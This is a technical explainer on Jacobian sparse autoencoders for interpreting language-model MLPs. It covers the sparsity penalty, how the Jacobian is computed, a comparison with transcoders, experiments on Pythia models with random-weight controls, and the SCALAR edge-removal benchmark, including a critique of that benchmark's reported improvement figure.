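L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

where MSE is the mean squared error and the sum runs over all pairs of an input and an output feature. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction errors. At most k² entries of the Jacobian can be non-zero, so the third term is λ times the average strength of the edges that are possible on that token. With λ at zero, the loss trains two ordinary TopK SAEs that have nothing to do with each other.

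The MLP's weights stay frozen, so the Jacobian penalty changes only the features that describe the computation. A reader of the announcement asked why one shouldn't prune the language model's weights instead, if the aim is a sparser computation. Pruning would change the computation itself and so produce a different model.

Ideally the penalty would count edges, but a count gives no useful gradient, for the same reason that L0 doesn't. The method also doesn't force any entry between two active features to be exactly zero, so a trained JSAE has many weak entries where an ideal graph would have none. According to the announcement, the Bristol group tried about a dozen penalties. One called SCAD, which stops growing once an entry is large, seemed slightly better than the sum of absolute values, but the group kept the simpler sum for the paper.

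The sum of absolute values measures total strength, so two edges of 0.5 together add as much to the penalty as one edge of 1. The sum is also computed separately for each token, so it does not directly make the same edges recur across the dataset.

Rescaling could lower this penalty without making the Jacobian sparser, much as it could defeat the L1 penalty. The first SAE could use shorter decoder directions, or the second could use longer ones. Farnik and colleagues prevent both by resetting every decoder direction to length one after each training step. The second SAE can still shrink a feature's Jacobian entries by making its encoder respond less to y, but the reconstruction error limits this because ŷ becomes less accurate.

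### A worked example

Replace the MLP with a simple linear map from two numbers to two numbers:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Its matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Let the output features be y₁ and y₂. If the input features are x₁ and x₂, each output depends on both inputs, so there are four edges.

Now let the input SAE use the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead, which are also perpendicular and of length one. Moving x by one unit along the first direction adds 1/√2 to both x₁ and x₂, so y₁ rises by √2 and y₂ stays put. Moving along the second direction raises y₂ by √2 and leaves y₁ alone. Two of the four edges are gone:

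| Input directions | Rows of the Jacobian | Edges | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | (√2, 0) and (0, √2) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

Both rows of the table describe the same map, but the penalty is lower for the second. Its sum of 2.83 is the lowest possible here for any choice of perpendicular, unit-length directions on either side. A penalty on squares would be equal for both rows, because rotating the directions never changes the sum of squares.

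*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows that if every layer of a network were linear, the Local Interaction Basis would connect each feature to just one feature in the next layer. But in a real MLP the Jacobian changes between tokens, so directions that remove connections on one token may add them on another.

An SAE is also less free to choose its directions than the example suggests. Suppose that on every token x is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). An SAE with k = 1 and the original directions reconstructs both exactly. With the rotated directions, (1, 0) is an equal mixture of the two features, so the best reconstruction using only one of them is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Setting k = 2 removes the error but makes two input features active on each token instead of one. If x were always a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the rotated directions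 would give both the sparser features and the sparser edges.

The penalty can therefore have the most effect when many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well. Such dictionaries probably exist, judging by how much Paulo and Belrose's TopK SAEs differed between random seeds.

End-to-end training discourages features that the model doesn't use, but the Jacobian penalty does not. If the MLP doesn't use some direction in x, a feature for that direction has a Jacobian column of zeros and adds nothing to the penalty, while including it still lowers the reconstruction error. Such a feature adds no edges, but it takes one of the k places on each token where it is active.

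### From a trillion entries to a thousand per token

Farnik and colleagues give typical sizes of about 1,000 tokens in a training batch and 32,000 features in each SAE. The Jacobians for one batch then have

1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 ≈ 1 trillion

entries, which would take up about four terabytes at four bytes each. The computation is feasible only because nearly all of them are zero.

An output feature that the second SAE's TopK step has set to zero stays at zero under a small change in the input, so its row of the Jacobian is zero. Inactive input features get zero columns because of the seemingly pointless first step of f_s. Without it, the derivative for an inactive input feature could be non-zero, even though activating that feature would leave k + 1 features active, which never happens in the first SAE's output. Only the k × k entries between active features remain, which for k = 32 is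 1,024 per token, or about a million per batch.

Automatic differentiation, the standard software method for computing derivatives, would still need k backward passes per token. Farnik and colleagues avoid this by deriving the entries by hand. Suppose that input feature j increases by a small amount δ:

1. The copy x̂ moves by δ d_j, where d_j is the feature's decoder direction.
2. Neuron l reads x̂ along a direction v_l, so its input changes by δ (v_l · d_j).
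3. Its output changes by that amount times g′(z_l), the slope of the MLP's nonlinear function at the neuron's current input z_l.
4. The neuron writes its output along a direction u_l, so the MLP's output moves by the sum of these changes, each along its own u_l.
5. Output feature i reads the MLP's output along its encoder direction w_i.

Dividing the result by δ gives

J_ij = Σ_l (w_i · u_l) g′(z_l) (v_l · d_j)

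with the sum running over the neurons. Each term is one route from the input feature to the output feature, and its size depends on how strongly the input feature drives the neuron, how responsive the neuron is at that moment, and how strongly the neuron drives the output feature.

To get all k × k entries at once, put the k active encoder directions into a matrix E, the k active decoder directions into D, the neurons' reading and writing directions into V and U, and the slopes along the diagonal of a matrix G. Then

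J = (E U) G (V D)

This takes three matrix products: E with U, V with D, and the two results with each other. Multiplying by G only rescales each neuron's contribution. Training then differentiates this small table with respect to the SAEs' weights in the usual way.

Because each entry is a sum over neurons, an edge can be weak even when individual neurons contribute strongly. If one neuron contributes +1 and another −1, the entry is zero. On a token where the second neuron's slope is zero and the first still contributes +1, the entry is +1. The derivative also treats the set of active output features as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a larger change to an input feature could push a new output feature into the top k or an old one out. However, Farnik and colleagues tested larger changes, and for most pairs the derivatives predicted the effects well.

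### Training time, and what the second SAE sees

They timed ten runs of each kind on Pythia-70M, with 32 times as many features as dimensions and 100 million tokens of text. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, a JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average and a single ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs are a fairer comparison, since studying an MLP this way requires two. They would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9%. This slowdown is far smaller than that of end-to-end training, because a JSAE needs only the activations on either side of the MLP and the MLP's weights.

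Farnik and colleagues initially trained the second SAE on MLP(x̂), the MLP's output given the first SAE's reconstruction x̂. This matches f_s exactly, but it made training unstable because every update to the first SAE changed the second's training data. Early on, the first SAE's reconstructions were meaningless, so the second had nothing useful to learn from, and the Jacobian penalty passed the instability back to the first.

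They switched to the true output, MLP(x). (The paper's equation gives the second encoder's input as x, which looks like a misprint for y.) This made training more stable, and they believe it is also more faithful to the model, since both SAEs now learn from activations that the model actually produces. The change introduces a small mismatch, because the function f_s still runs through x̂ and so reproduces the second SAE's activations only as closely as x̂ matches x.

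### One MLP at a time

Farnik and colleagues presented the method for a single MLP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Its edges connect the MLP's input features to its output features. The method doesn't connect these to features at the next MLP, because the first MLP's output joins the residual stream and passes through an attention block before reaching it. An analyst can learn what an output feature depends on within the layer, but can't follow a computation through the model. *SCALAR* later extended the formula to include the residual connection around an MLP, after replacing the model's normalisation step with a simpler function.

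Attention would be much harder to include because the number of possible edges grows with the length of the text. With k = 32, the thousandth token alone has about a million possible edges, as many as the MLP method handles in a whole batch.

The formula also assumes an MLP in the style of GPT-2, in which each neuron applies a function to one weighted sum of the inputs. Most language models of recent years have gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two such quantities together:

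neuron output = g(a) × b

Here a and b are separate weighted sums of the input. By the product rule, the derivative has two terms, one for the change in a and one for the change in b, so the Jacobian needs a few more matrix products but still takes little compute. Farnik and colleagues expected this extension to be fairly easy, which seems right for the calculation. But a commenter on the announcement questioned whether the edges would be as sparse, pointing to evidence that transcoders, another method for interpreting MLPs, do worse on gated models.

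The method also relies on TopK for convenience, because TopK fixes the number of active features per token. With other kinds of SAE, that number varies, so the Jacobians differ in size and researchers have to decide how to divide the penalty between tokens with many possible edges and tokens with few. One drawback of TopK, acknowledged in the paper, is that it sometimes encourages features that are active on a large share of all tokens.

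### Transcoders, the main alternative

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider one that has a sparse hidden layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it almost exactly like an SAE:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec h + b_dec

The difference lies in the target, which is the MLP's output instead of x itself:

L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ h_i

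Each transcoder feature therefore reads one direction in the MLP's input and writes another in its output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a given L0, the transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output, although the learning rate had been tuned only for the transcoders. In a blind test, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's input.

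They wanted to know how features connect in general, and they argue that SAEs on either side of an MLP can't show this. Suppose an experiment on one prompt finds that an input feature for Polish surnames activates some output feature. It doesn't show whether English surnames would activate that output feature too, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active when the output feature isn't. The derivative through the MLP depends on the text, as in the *pourquoi* example, so the experiment shows how the features connect only on that prompt.

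With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature m in a later layer, on the same token, is

h_i × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of m)

Only h_i depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of zero contributes nothing, but the connection has a strength of 0.5 in every text. That makes connections easier to summarise without making them fewer, because two directions with hundreds of components are almost never exactly perpendicular. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer, which allows about 27 billion such connections between any two layers. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature on one prompt, keep only the strongest contributions to it, and repeat the process for each feature they kept. (A cross-layer transcoder,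 a later variant, predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs as well as its own.)

The two methods compare as follows:

| | JSAE pair | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| The original MLP | Stays in place | Gives way to an approximation |
| What training makes sparse | Features at the input and output, and the edges between them | The hidden layer |
| What an edge connects | Features on either side of one MLP | Features in different layers |
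| Strength of an edge | Varies with the text | An activation times a fixed weight |

Farnik and colleagues did not compare JSAEs with transcoders numerically. In their account, an analyst can learn from a transcoder feature that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, and from a JSAE that the MLP computed an output feature from only a few input features. Because these are different kinds of information, they saw no meaningful way to score the methods against each other without first developing much more general tools for judging explanations of MLP circuits.

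A commenter on the announcement was unconvinced, because JSAEs and transcoders both aim to find interpretable circuits, and wanted to see how those circuits differ. The objection has some merit, since one could train both on the same MLP, match them on cross-entropy loss increase, and count how many features and edges an analyst would have to examine on the same prompts. This comparison would need no new way of scoring explanations, though reading a JSAE edge and a transcoder feature may take different amounts of effort.

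## What Jacobian sparse autoencoders achieved in experiments

Farnik and colleagues compared JSAEs with pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs, which are equivalent to JSAEs with λ set to zero. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives on each token and worsened reconstruction only slightly. It is much less clear how many interactions this leaves for an analyst to read.

### Large derivatives on each token

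The experiments used three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each pair of SAEs was trained with k = 32 on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. The dictionaries for Pythia-410m had 65,536 features, 64 times the number of dimensions. For the smaller models, this ratio was 32 in the main runs and 64 in many supplementary runs. Most of the detailed results come from a single MLP in each model.

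Since the penalty doesn't make entries between active features exactly zero, Farnik and colleagues counted the entries whose absolute values exceeded small thresholds. They expressed each count as a share of the 1,024 possible entries per token and averaged it over 10 million tokens. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the JSAE had a far smaller share of entries above each threshold than the ordinary pair. The same was true of the other two models.

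The paper shows these shares as bar charts, but a table in an appendix gives a sense of the sizes involved. For every pair of features that were active together in a sample of web text, it records the average absolute value of their Jacobian entry. These are the figures for JSAEs:

| Model and layer | Median pair | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
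| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

Farnik and colleagues used 0.01 when they needed a single threshold. In Pythia-410m, the median pair is far below that, while the strongest entries they show reach 0.4, nearly 600 times the median. In Pythia-70m, the median pair is just below 0.01, so a large minority of pairs could count as edges.

The median entry is about 13 times smaller in the largest model than in the smallest. The larger model's MLP may have sparser interactions, or all its derivatives may be smaller. A fixed threshold can't distinguish between these explanations, and this problem also affects several of the results below.

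### What the penalty costs

With a small λ, the SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Above λ = 1, every quality measure gets worse. Farnik and colleagues found a range between these where the Jacobian is much sparser and the model's predictions are only slightly worse. The best λ was around 0.5 for Pythia-410m and around 1 for Pythia-70m.

The measure of harm to predictions was the increase in cross-entropy loss from inserting an SAE's copy of an activation, divided by the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. The trade-off against Jacobian sparsity uses the average of this score over the two SAEs, which obscures the fact that nearly all of the damage from a large λ is to the output SAE, while the input SAE barely changes. λ also strongly affects how many of the output SAE's features are dead or very rarely active.

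Farnik and colleagues left the reason for this imbalance to future work. One possible reason is that the output SAE can lower the penalty by shrinking its encoder directions, though this worsens the reconstruction. The input SAE can't do the same, because it enters the Jacobian through its decoder directions, which training holds at length one.

With λ fixed at 1, the output SAEs were consistently worse than the input SAEs, and both types did worse in the middle layers than in early or late ones. The best λ may therefore differ between layers. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but produced more dead features, especially in the output SAE.

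JSAE features seem about as easy to interpret as ordinary SAE features. The test was "fuzzing", in which a language model reads an explanation of a feature and judges whether highlighted tokens in a passage activate it. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs scored about the same on all layers of Pythia-70m and on every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* adds that JSAEs may score slightly higher, but that the difference may not be statistically significant.

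### Sparser or just smaller?

The L1 penalty rewards smaller entries whether or not they become sparser. If it halved every entry, fewer would exceed 0.01, but the pattern of interactions would be exactly the same. Farnik and colleagues address this objection by comparing several norms of the Jacobian. The L_p norm of a list of entries is

(Σ |J_ij|^p)^(1/p)

For p = 1, the norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and weak entries can add up to a large share of it if there are many. As p grows, the largest entries dominate, and in the limit the norm equals the largest absolute value.

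Suppose that a token has one entry of 1 and nine entries of 0.2. The table shows what happens if all ten are halved, and what happens if only the nine weak ones shrink, to 0.02:

| | Entries above 0.15 | L1 | L2 | L4 | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2.80 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All entries halved | 1 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the weak entries shrink | 1 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

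Halving every entry and removing the weak entries both reduce the threshold count from 10 to 1. Halving also halves every norm, whereas removing the weak entries lowers the L1 norm a lot but leaves the L4 norm and the largest entry alone.

At layer 4 of Pythia-70m, averaged over a million tokens, the norms mostly followed the second pattern. The Jacobian shrank slightly overall, but Farnik and colleagues conclude that most of the change was a real increase in sparsity. This is good evidence that the penalty does more than shrink everything, although it comes from one layer of the smallest model. It also doesn't show how much of the fall in threshold counts at other layers comes from shrinkage.

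*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* suggests dividing each Jacobian by a norm that depends on its largest entries before applying the threshold. This would give a better count, but the paper warns that the method has problems of its own and leaves the question of how to measure sparsity properly to later work.

### Ordinary SAEs on random models

One way to test an interpretability method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method scores just as well there, its scores can't be evidence that it has found something learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to ordinary TopK SAEs. Three of the four Bristol researchers also worked on JSAEs.

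Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A second did this too but kept the learned token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the first layer. A third used the model's weights from before training. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input had no consistent meaning.

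In the larger models, the fuzzing scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the scores for the meaningless input stayed close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar as well. Language itself may explain part of this. Most words and topics are rare, so the vectors that enter the model may already be sparse sums of directions. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of D are their directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

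Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE could still find it. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They did not settle which effect matters more.

One difference was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the randomised models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. A feature active on a single word is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score without revealing anything about what the model learned.

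Heap and colleagues' result means that similar fuzzing scores for JSAEs and ordinary SAEs are weak evidence about whether either kind captures the model's computation. This applies less strongly to the smallest model in the JSAE experiments, because at 70 million parameters the randomised networks scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models.

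### The Jacobian on random models

Farnik and colleagues then used the same kind of control for the Jacobian. They trained JSAEs and ordinary SAE pairs on re-initialised versions of Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m and again counted the entries above each threshold.

With ordinary SAEs, the trained model's Jacobian was somewhat sparser than the random model's. With JSAEs, the difference was much larger, because the penalty reduced the number of large entries far more in the trained model than in the random one. "Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders" interprets this to mean that language models learn sparse interactions, and that JSAEs are better at finding them than ordinary SAEs.

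A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* objected that the measured sparsity might reflect only a change of scale. If training did nothing to an MLP except multiply its output by a small constant c, every derivative would shrink by the same factor, and fewer entries of the Jacobian would exceed the threshold. The model would appear to have learned sparse interactions, although only the scale of its computation had changed. The SAEs would not correct for this, because their decoder directions have length one, so the output features' activations must shrink along with the MLP's output.

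The objection also applies to the penalty's larger improvement in the trained model. Suppose the entries of two Jacobians follow bell curves around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Halving every entry reduces the share with absolute value above 0.01 from 92% to 84% in the first and from 32% to 5% in the second. The same change looks like a 9% reduction in one and an 86% reduction in the other only because the second started closer to the threshold.

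How much this matters depends on how the random weights were chosen, which the paper doesn't specify. Matching their variance to that of each trained weight matrix, as Heap and colleagues did in two of their versions, would limit the difference in scale. If the model's initial weights were used instead, their scale could be very different from that of the trained weights.

The commenter proposed reporting a measure that does not depend on overall scale, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, but pointed out that this would also be imperfect. Stretching the model's activations along one output feature's direction makes that feature's Jacobian entries larger relative to the others, which can change the ratio even though the model still computes the same thing in different units.

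Farnik agreed with much of this. She thought that dividing by the L4 norm or the largest entry would work better than dividing by the L2 norm, which depends too much on the many small entries. She also agreed that the comparison with random models needed more data, and said she didn't see it as a central claim of the paper. But it is one of the main results in the abstract of the version that Farnik and colleagues published in July 2025, which says that models appear to learn sparse interactions through training.

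The control shows that the penalty doesn't produce equally low counts on every MLP. If it did, the method would reveal nothing about the model. But the evidence for real sparsity comes from comparing norms between JSAEs and ordinary SAEs. No one has yet compared them between trained and random models, so the claim that training creates sparse interactions remains plausible but unproven. The control also can't show that the edges in a trained model's JSAE are the ones the model relies on, and the announcement leaves that question open.

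### Do small derivatives mean small effects?

A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. An output feature might have a derivative of zero at the input feature's current value and still change a lot if the input feature switched off. Farnik and colleagues tested for this by varying one active input feature at a time, holding the others fixed, and recording the value of one output feature. They examined the resulting curve for each pair of features over input activations from zero to at least 5, twice the median of 2.5.

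Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines. Their derivative is constant, so it describes the whole relationship. Another 10% had the form of a JumpReLU, where the output feature is zero up to some point, then jumps and follows a straight line. The remaining 2% had other shapes, most of them close to straight. JSAEs had more straight curves than ordinary SAEs.

A second test compared the derivative with the change in the output feature when 1 was subtracted from the input feature's activation. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the two were nearly equal for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs.

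These figures are encouraging, but they describe pairs chosen without regard to strength, and most pairs in a JSAE have a derivative close to zero. The output in such pairs usually barely changes, so the curve looks straight and the derivative predicts the result easily. The overall percentages could therefore stay high even if the derivative were less reliable for strong pairs, which matter most to an analyst. The smaller derivatives in JSAEs might also partly explain their greater share of straight curves.

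In a sample from Pythia-70m, 2.1% of pairs failed because the output feature changed a lot despite a derivative near zero, and another 0.4% failed for other reasons. The first group generally had a JumpReLU curve, with the input feature's activation just above the jump. Subtracting 1 from that activation moved it below the jump, and the output feature went to zero.

The output SAE's TopK step probably causes many of these jumps. Suppose the 32nd largest output feature activation on a token is 0.50 and the 33rd is 0.49. If a change to the input raises the 33rd to 0.51, the feature that was 32nd drops out of the top 32 and its activation falls from 0.50 to zero, even if its own derivative is zero. This is a real effect on the SAE's features, but it is little evidence of how the MLP works.

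Two percent of the 1,024 active pairs on a token is about 20 pairs. Whether that is a lot depends on how many large entries the JSAE keeps, which can be roughly estimated for Pythia-410m from the appendix table. If the pairs' average strengths follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities with many small values and a few large ones, the table's median and mean imply that about 3% of pairs exceed 0.01. That would be around 30 entries per token, assuming that common pairs are no stronger than rare ones. If the true number is near 30, someone who reads only the large entries would miss about two effects for every three entries they read.

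For Pythia-70m, the same calculation gives about 450 large entries per token, so 20 missed effects would matter much less, though 450 edges on one token is already a lot to read. An analyst can avoid relying on derivatives by removing edges and measuring what changes, which is how the SCALAR benchmark later tested JSAEs.

If few features interact, the Jacobian must be sparse, but Farnik and colleagues accept that a sparse Jacobian doesn't prove that few features interact. Their linearity tests make that inference reasonable for most pairs of features on a given token.

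### From one token to the whole dataset

All the threshold counts are averages over tokens, and the penalty does not directly encourage tokens to share edges. A low count per token therefore doesn't guarantee a low total number of distinct edges across the data.

Farnik and colleagues' histogram of Jacobian entries, which contains 1,024 entries from each of 10 million tokens (10.24 billion in total), shows that few entries are large. They interpret this as showing that relatively few pairs of features account for a very large part of the computation. But the histogram doesn't show how many different pairs produce the large entries, because one pair that is strong on a thousand tokens contributes as many large entries as a thousand pairs that are each strong on one token.

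The appendix table comes closer to answering this. It also reports how often each pair of features was active together in the first 10,000 documents of C4, a collection of web pages:

| Model and layer | Median occurrences per pair | Mean occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 179 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 63 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 119 |

A few pairs occur extremely often, but most occur very rarely. In Pythia-410m, half of the pairs occurred six times or fewer in the whole sample.

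The means also give an estimate of how many different pairs there were. With 1,024 active pairs on each token and an average of 119 occurrences per pair, the number of different pairs is about

1,024 / 119 ≈ 8.6

times the number of tokens. If the documents averaged 400 tokens, the sample had 4 million tokens and about 34 million different pairs. This is less than 1% of the 4.3 billion possible pairs, so real text does reuse pairs a great deal. But even if only 1% of the 34 million were strong enough to matter, an analyst would have about 340,000 edges to read for a single MLP in a small model.

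The table has better news about how stable each edge is from token to token. On average over pairs, the standard deviation of an entry was about 30% of its average absolute value in the two smaller models and 46% in Pythia-410m. An edge that is strong on one token therefore tends to be fairly strong on others, so someone who has understood it once may not have to start again each time. (Pairs that occurred only a few times probably make the entries look steadier than they are.)

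The table covers only JSAEs. Farnik and colleagues do not report the same figures for ordinary SAEs, or how many different pairs exceed a threshold at least once with either method. Readers need these numbers to tell whether the penalty reduces the total number of pairs to read, and the team could have computed them from its 10 million tokens of Jacobians.

### Reading the strongest pairs

Reducing the number of edges is less useful if nobody can understand the ones that remain. Farnik and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs of features with the largest average Jacobian entries and collected passages in which those entries were strongest.

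In 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m, the size of a Jacobian entry was only weakly correlated with the activations of the two features it connects. The correlations were mostly about 0.1, though the researchers had expected large entries to go with strong activations. An analyst therefore can't find the important edges on a token by looking for its most active features, and has to compute the Jacobian.

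Four of the pairs they describe, all from layer 15 of Pythia-410m, are:

| Input feature | Output feature | Largest Jacobian entry |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a negative contraction, such as "didn" in "didn't" | The same | 0.40 |
| Weakly "there", strongly a following "may" or "would" | Both kinds of token | 0.33 |
| Parts of German names | The same | 0.28 |
| "non-" | The same | 0.25 |

The last pair is close to what the method is supposed to find. In one passage, the input feature reaches an activation of 16.6 and the derivative reaches 0.253. If both occur on the same token and the relationship is a straight line, the input feature contributes

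0.253 × 16.6 ≈ 4.2

to the output feature, whose activation is 4.1. A single edge then accounts for practically all of the output feature's activation, and an analyst could ignore the other 31 active inputs.

However, three of the four pairs connect two features that respond to the same thing. These three pairs show that the MLP preserves a piece of information, but they don't show it combining several pieces into something new, as in the earlier example of French text and questions. The appendix also looks at one pair at a time, so it doesn't explain any output feature in terms of all its strong inputs. Farnik and colleagues found the pairs generally interpretable but say that interpreting them properly is a very subtle and complex problem.

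Another commenter on the announcement wrote that the paper would be much more compelling with a clear win on some measure of interpretability or a compelling example. Farnik completely agreed and said she would have done much more with additional engineering time.

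## Counting interactions by removing them: the SCALAR benchmark of November 2025

Farnik and colleagues counted large derivatives one token at a time, so they did not measure how many different edges are needed to reproduce an MLP's effect across many texts. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues measured something close to this. They deleted edges between two SAEs, starting with the weakest, much as Bushnaq and colleagues had done without SAEs. They recorded how far this moved the model's predictions from the original ones.

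The main experiments use a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. It predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time and is over 300 times smaller than the smallest model in the JSAE experiments. Each ordinary SAE or JSAE has 512 features, so a pair has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible edges, which is few enough to rank them all.

### How the score works

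The procedure takes an earlier and a later SAE and has five steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each earlier feature affects each later feature, and rank all the edges.
2. Keep the n strongest edges and delete the rest.
3. Recompute each later feature using only the earlier features that still have an edge to it.
4. Decode the later features, run the rest of the model, and compute the KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions, averaged over 50 prompts.
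5. Repeat this for 35 values of n between 1 and 262,144, draw the curve of KL divergence against n, and take the area under it.

That area is the SCALAR score. A lower score is better, because it means the predictions stay close to the original with fewer edges.

For the ranking, Fillingham and colleagues used integrated gradients. If the earlier features have activations v and a later feature is a function f of them, the attribution to earlier feature i is

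a_i = v_i ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂v_i at the point zv) dz

The method multiplies all the earlier features by a factor z, which rises from 0 to 1, and adds up the later feature's response to feature i as z rises. In the earlier example, the feature for *pourquoi* equals ReLU(French + question − 1.5), so its value is 0.5 when both inputs are 1. The ReLU is active only when z is above 0.75, so French and question each get an attribution of 0.25, and these add up to the feature's value of 0.5. The Jacobian, taken only at z = 1, gives 1 for each input.

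They approximated the integral with five points and computed the attributions on 576 samples. An edge's rank depends on the root mean square of its attributions, so an attribution of 1 on one sample in a hundred counts as much as 0.1 on every sample. Repeating the calculation with different samples gave nearly the same ranking scores.

The third step can have a larger effect than the attributions suggest. If the French edge is kept but the question edge is removed, the *pourquoi* feature becomes ReLU(1 − 1.5), which is zero. Removing an edge with an attribution of 0.25 has eliminated the feature's entire activation of 0.5, because the MLP needs both inputs together. Removal tests therefore capture combinations that separate edge strengths miss. They are also slow, because each later feature can have a different set of inputs and so need its own run through the MLP. Scoring one pair of SAEs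 took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 computer.

### What the area measures

A pair of SAEs can score badly because its graph is dense or because its copy of the activations is poor. Suppose that two pairs each have 1,000 possible edges and a KL divergence of 2 with one edge kept. In each case the divergence falls in a straight line to some lowest value and stays there:

| | Edges needed to reach the lowest value | Lowest KL divergence | Area |
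|---|---|---|---|
| Dense graph, good copy | 500 | 0.1 | 574 |
| Sparse graph, poor copy | 100 | 0.5 | 574 |

The scores are equal, but an analyst would have five times as many edges to read in the first case. To separate the two causes, Fillingham and colleagues also computed a version of the score that compares the predictions with those of the same SAE pair with all its edges in place, which makes errors in the copy matter much less.

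Neither version gives extra weight to graphs small enough for a person to read. The area weights every edge equally, and three quarters of the horizontal axis lies above 65,536 edges. The range up to 1,024 edges, already a lot to read for one MLP, takes up only 0.4% of the axis. The paper plots the curves, which show how many edges are enough for a given accuracy, but doesn't tabulate their values.

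### Jacobian SAEs against ordinary ones

For each MLP, Fillingham and colleagues trained JSAEs with twelve non-zero values of λ from 0.001 to 0.01, and reported the one with the lowest score. (These values aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 1 that Farnik and colleagues preferred, partly because this version of the loss doesn't divide the penalty by k².)

| Layer | Best λ | TopK score | JSAE score | Published change |
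|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0018 | 980 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 0.0033 | 156,900 | 141,600 | 9.6% better |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 134,700 | 153,600 | 14.1% worse |

Choosing λ by the score favours the JSAEs, because the best of twelve noisy results tends to look better than it would on new prompts. The JSAEs still did worse than the ordinary SAEs at two of the four layers. Their gains at layers 1 and 2 are probably more than noise, since the JSAEs beat the ordinary SAEs with each of the four smallest penalties at layer 1 and each of the seven smallest at layer 2.

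The change at layer 0 is proportionally large but too small in absolute terms to matter much. Dividing a score by the 262,144 edges gives the average KL divergence along the curve, which rises from about 0.004 to 0.026 at layer 0 and falls from 0.60 to 0.54 at layer 2.

The paper's abstract reports an overall improvement of 8.54% for JSAEs, but the scores add up to about 348,000 for the ordinary SAEs and 344,000 for the JSAEs, an improvement of only 1.2%. The published figure seems to come from a mistake with units. One of the paper's summary tables prints the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000. Adding the printed numbers without converting them gives 8.57 and 7.84. Before these sums are rounded, the second is 8.54% lower than the first, which matches the abstract. *SCALAR* had not been corrected as of March 2026, when its only version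 was the original of 10 November 2025.

Using JSAEs at layers 1 and 2 and ordinary SAEs at the other two would give a total of about 319,000, an improvement of 8.3%. This is close to the published figure by coincidence, but it is a fairer estimate of the method's benefit to someone who can choose where to apply it.

### A thinner graph of a poorer copy

The penalty looks far more effective when the comparison is with the SAE pair's own output:

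| Layer | TopK | JSAE with the λ chosen above | Lowest JSAE score at any λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,510 | 8,870 | 1,990 |
| 1 | 42,200 | 22,000 | 8,100 |
| 2 | 102,700 | 70,700 | 9,500 |
| 3 | 38,600 | 67,100 | 56,300 |

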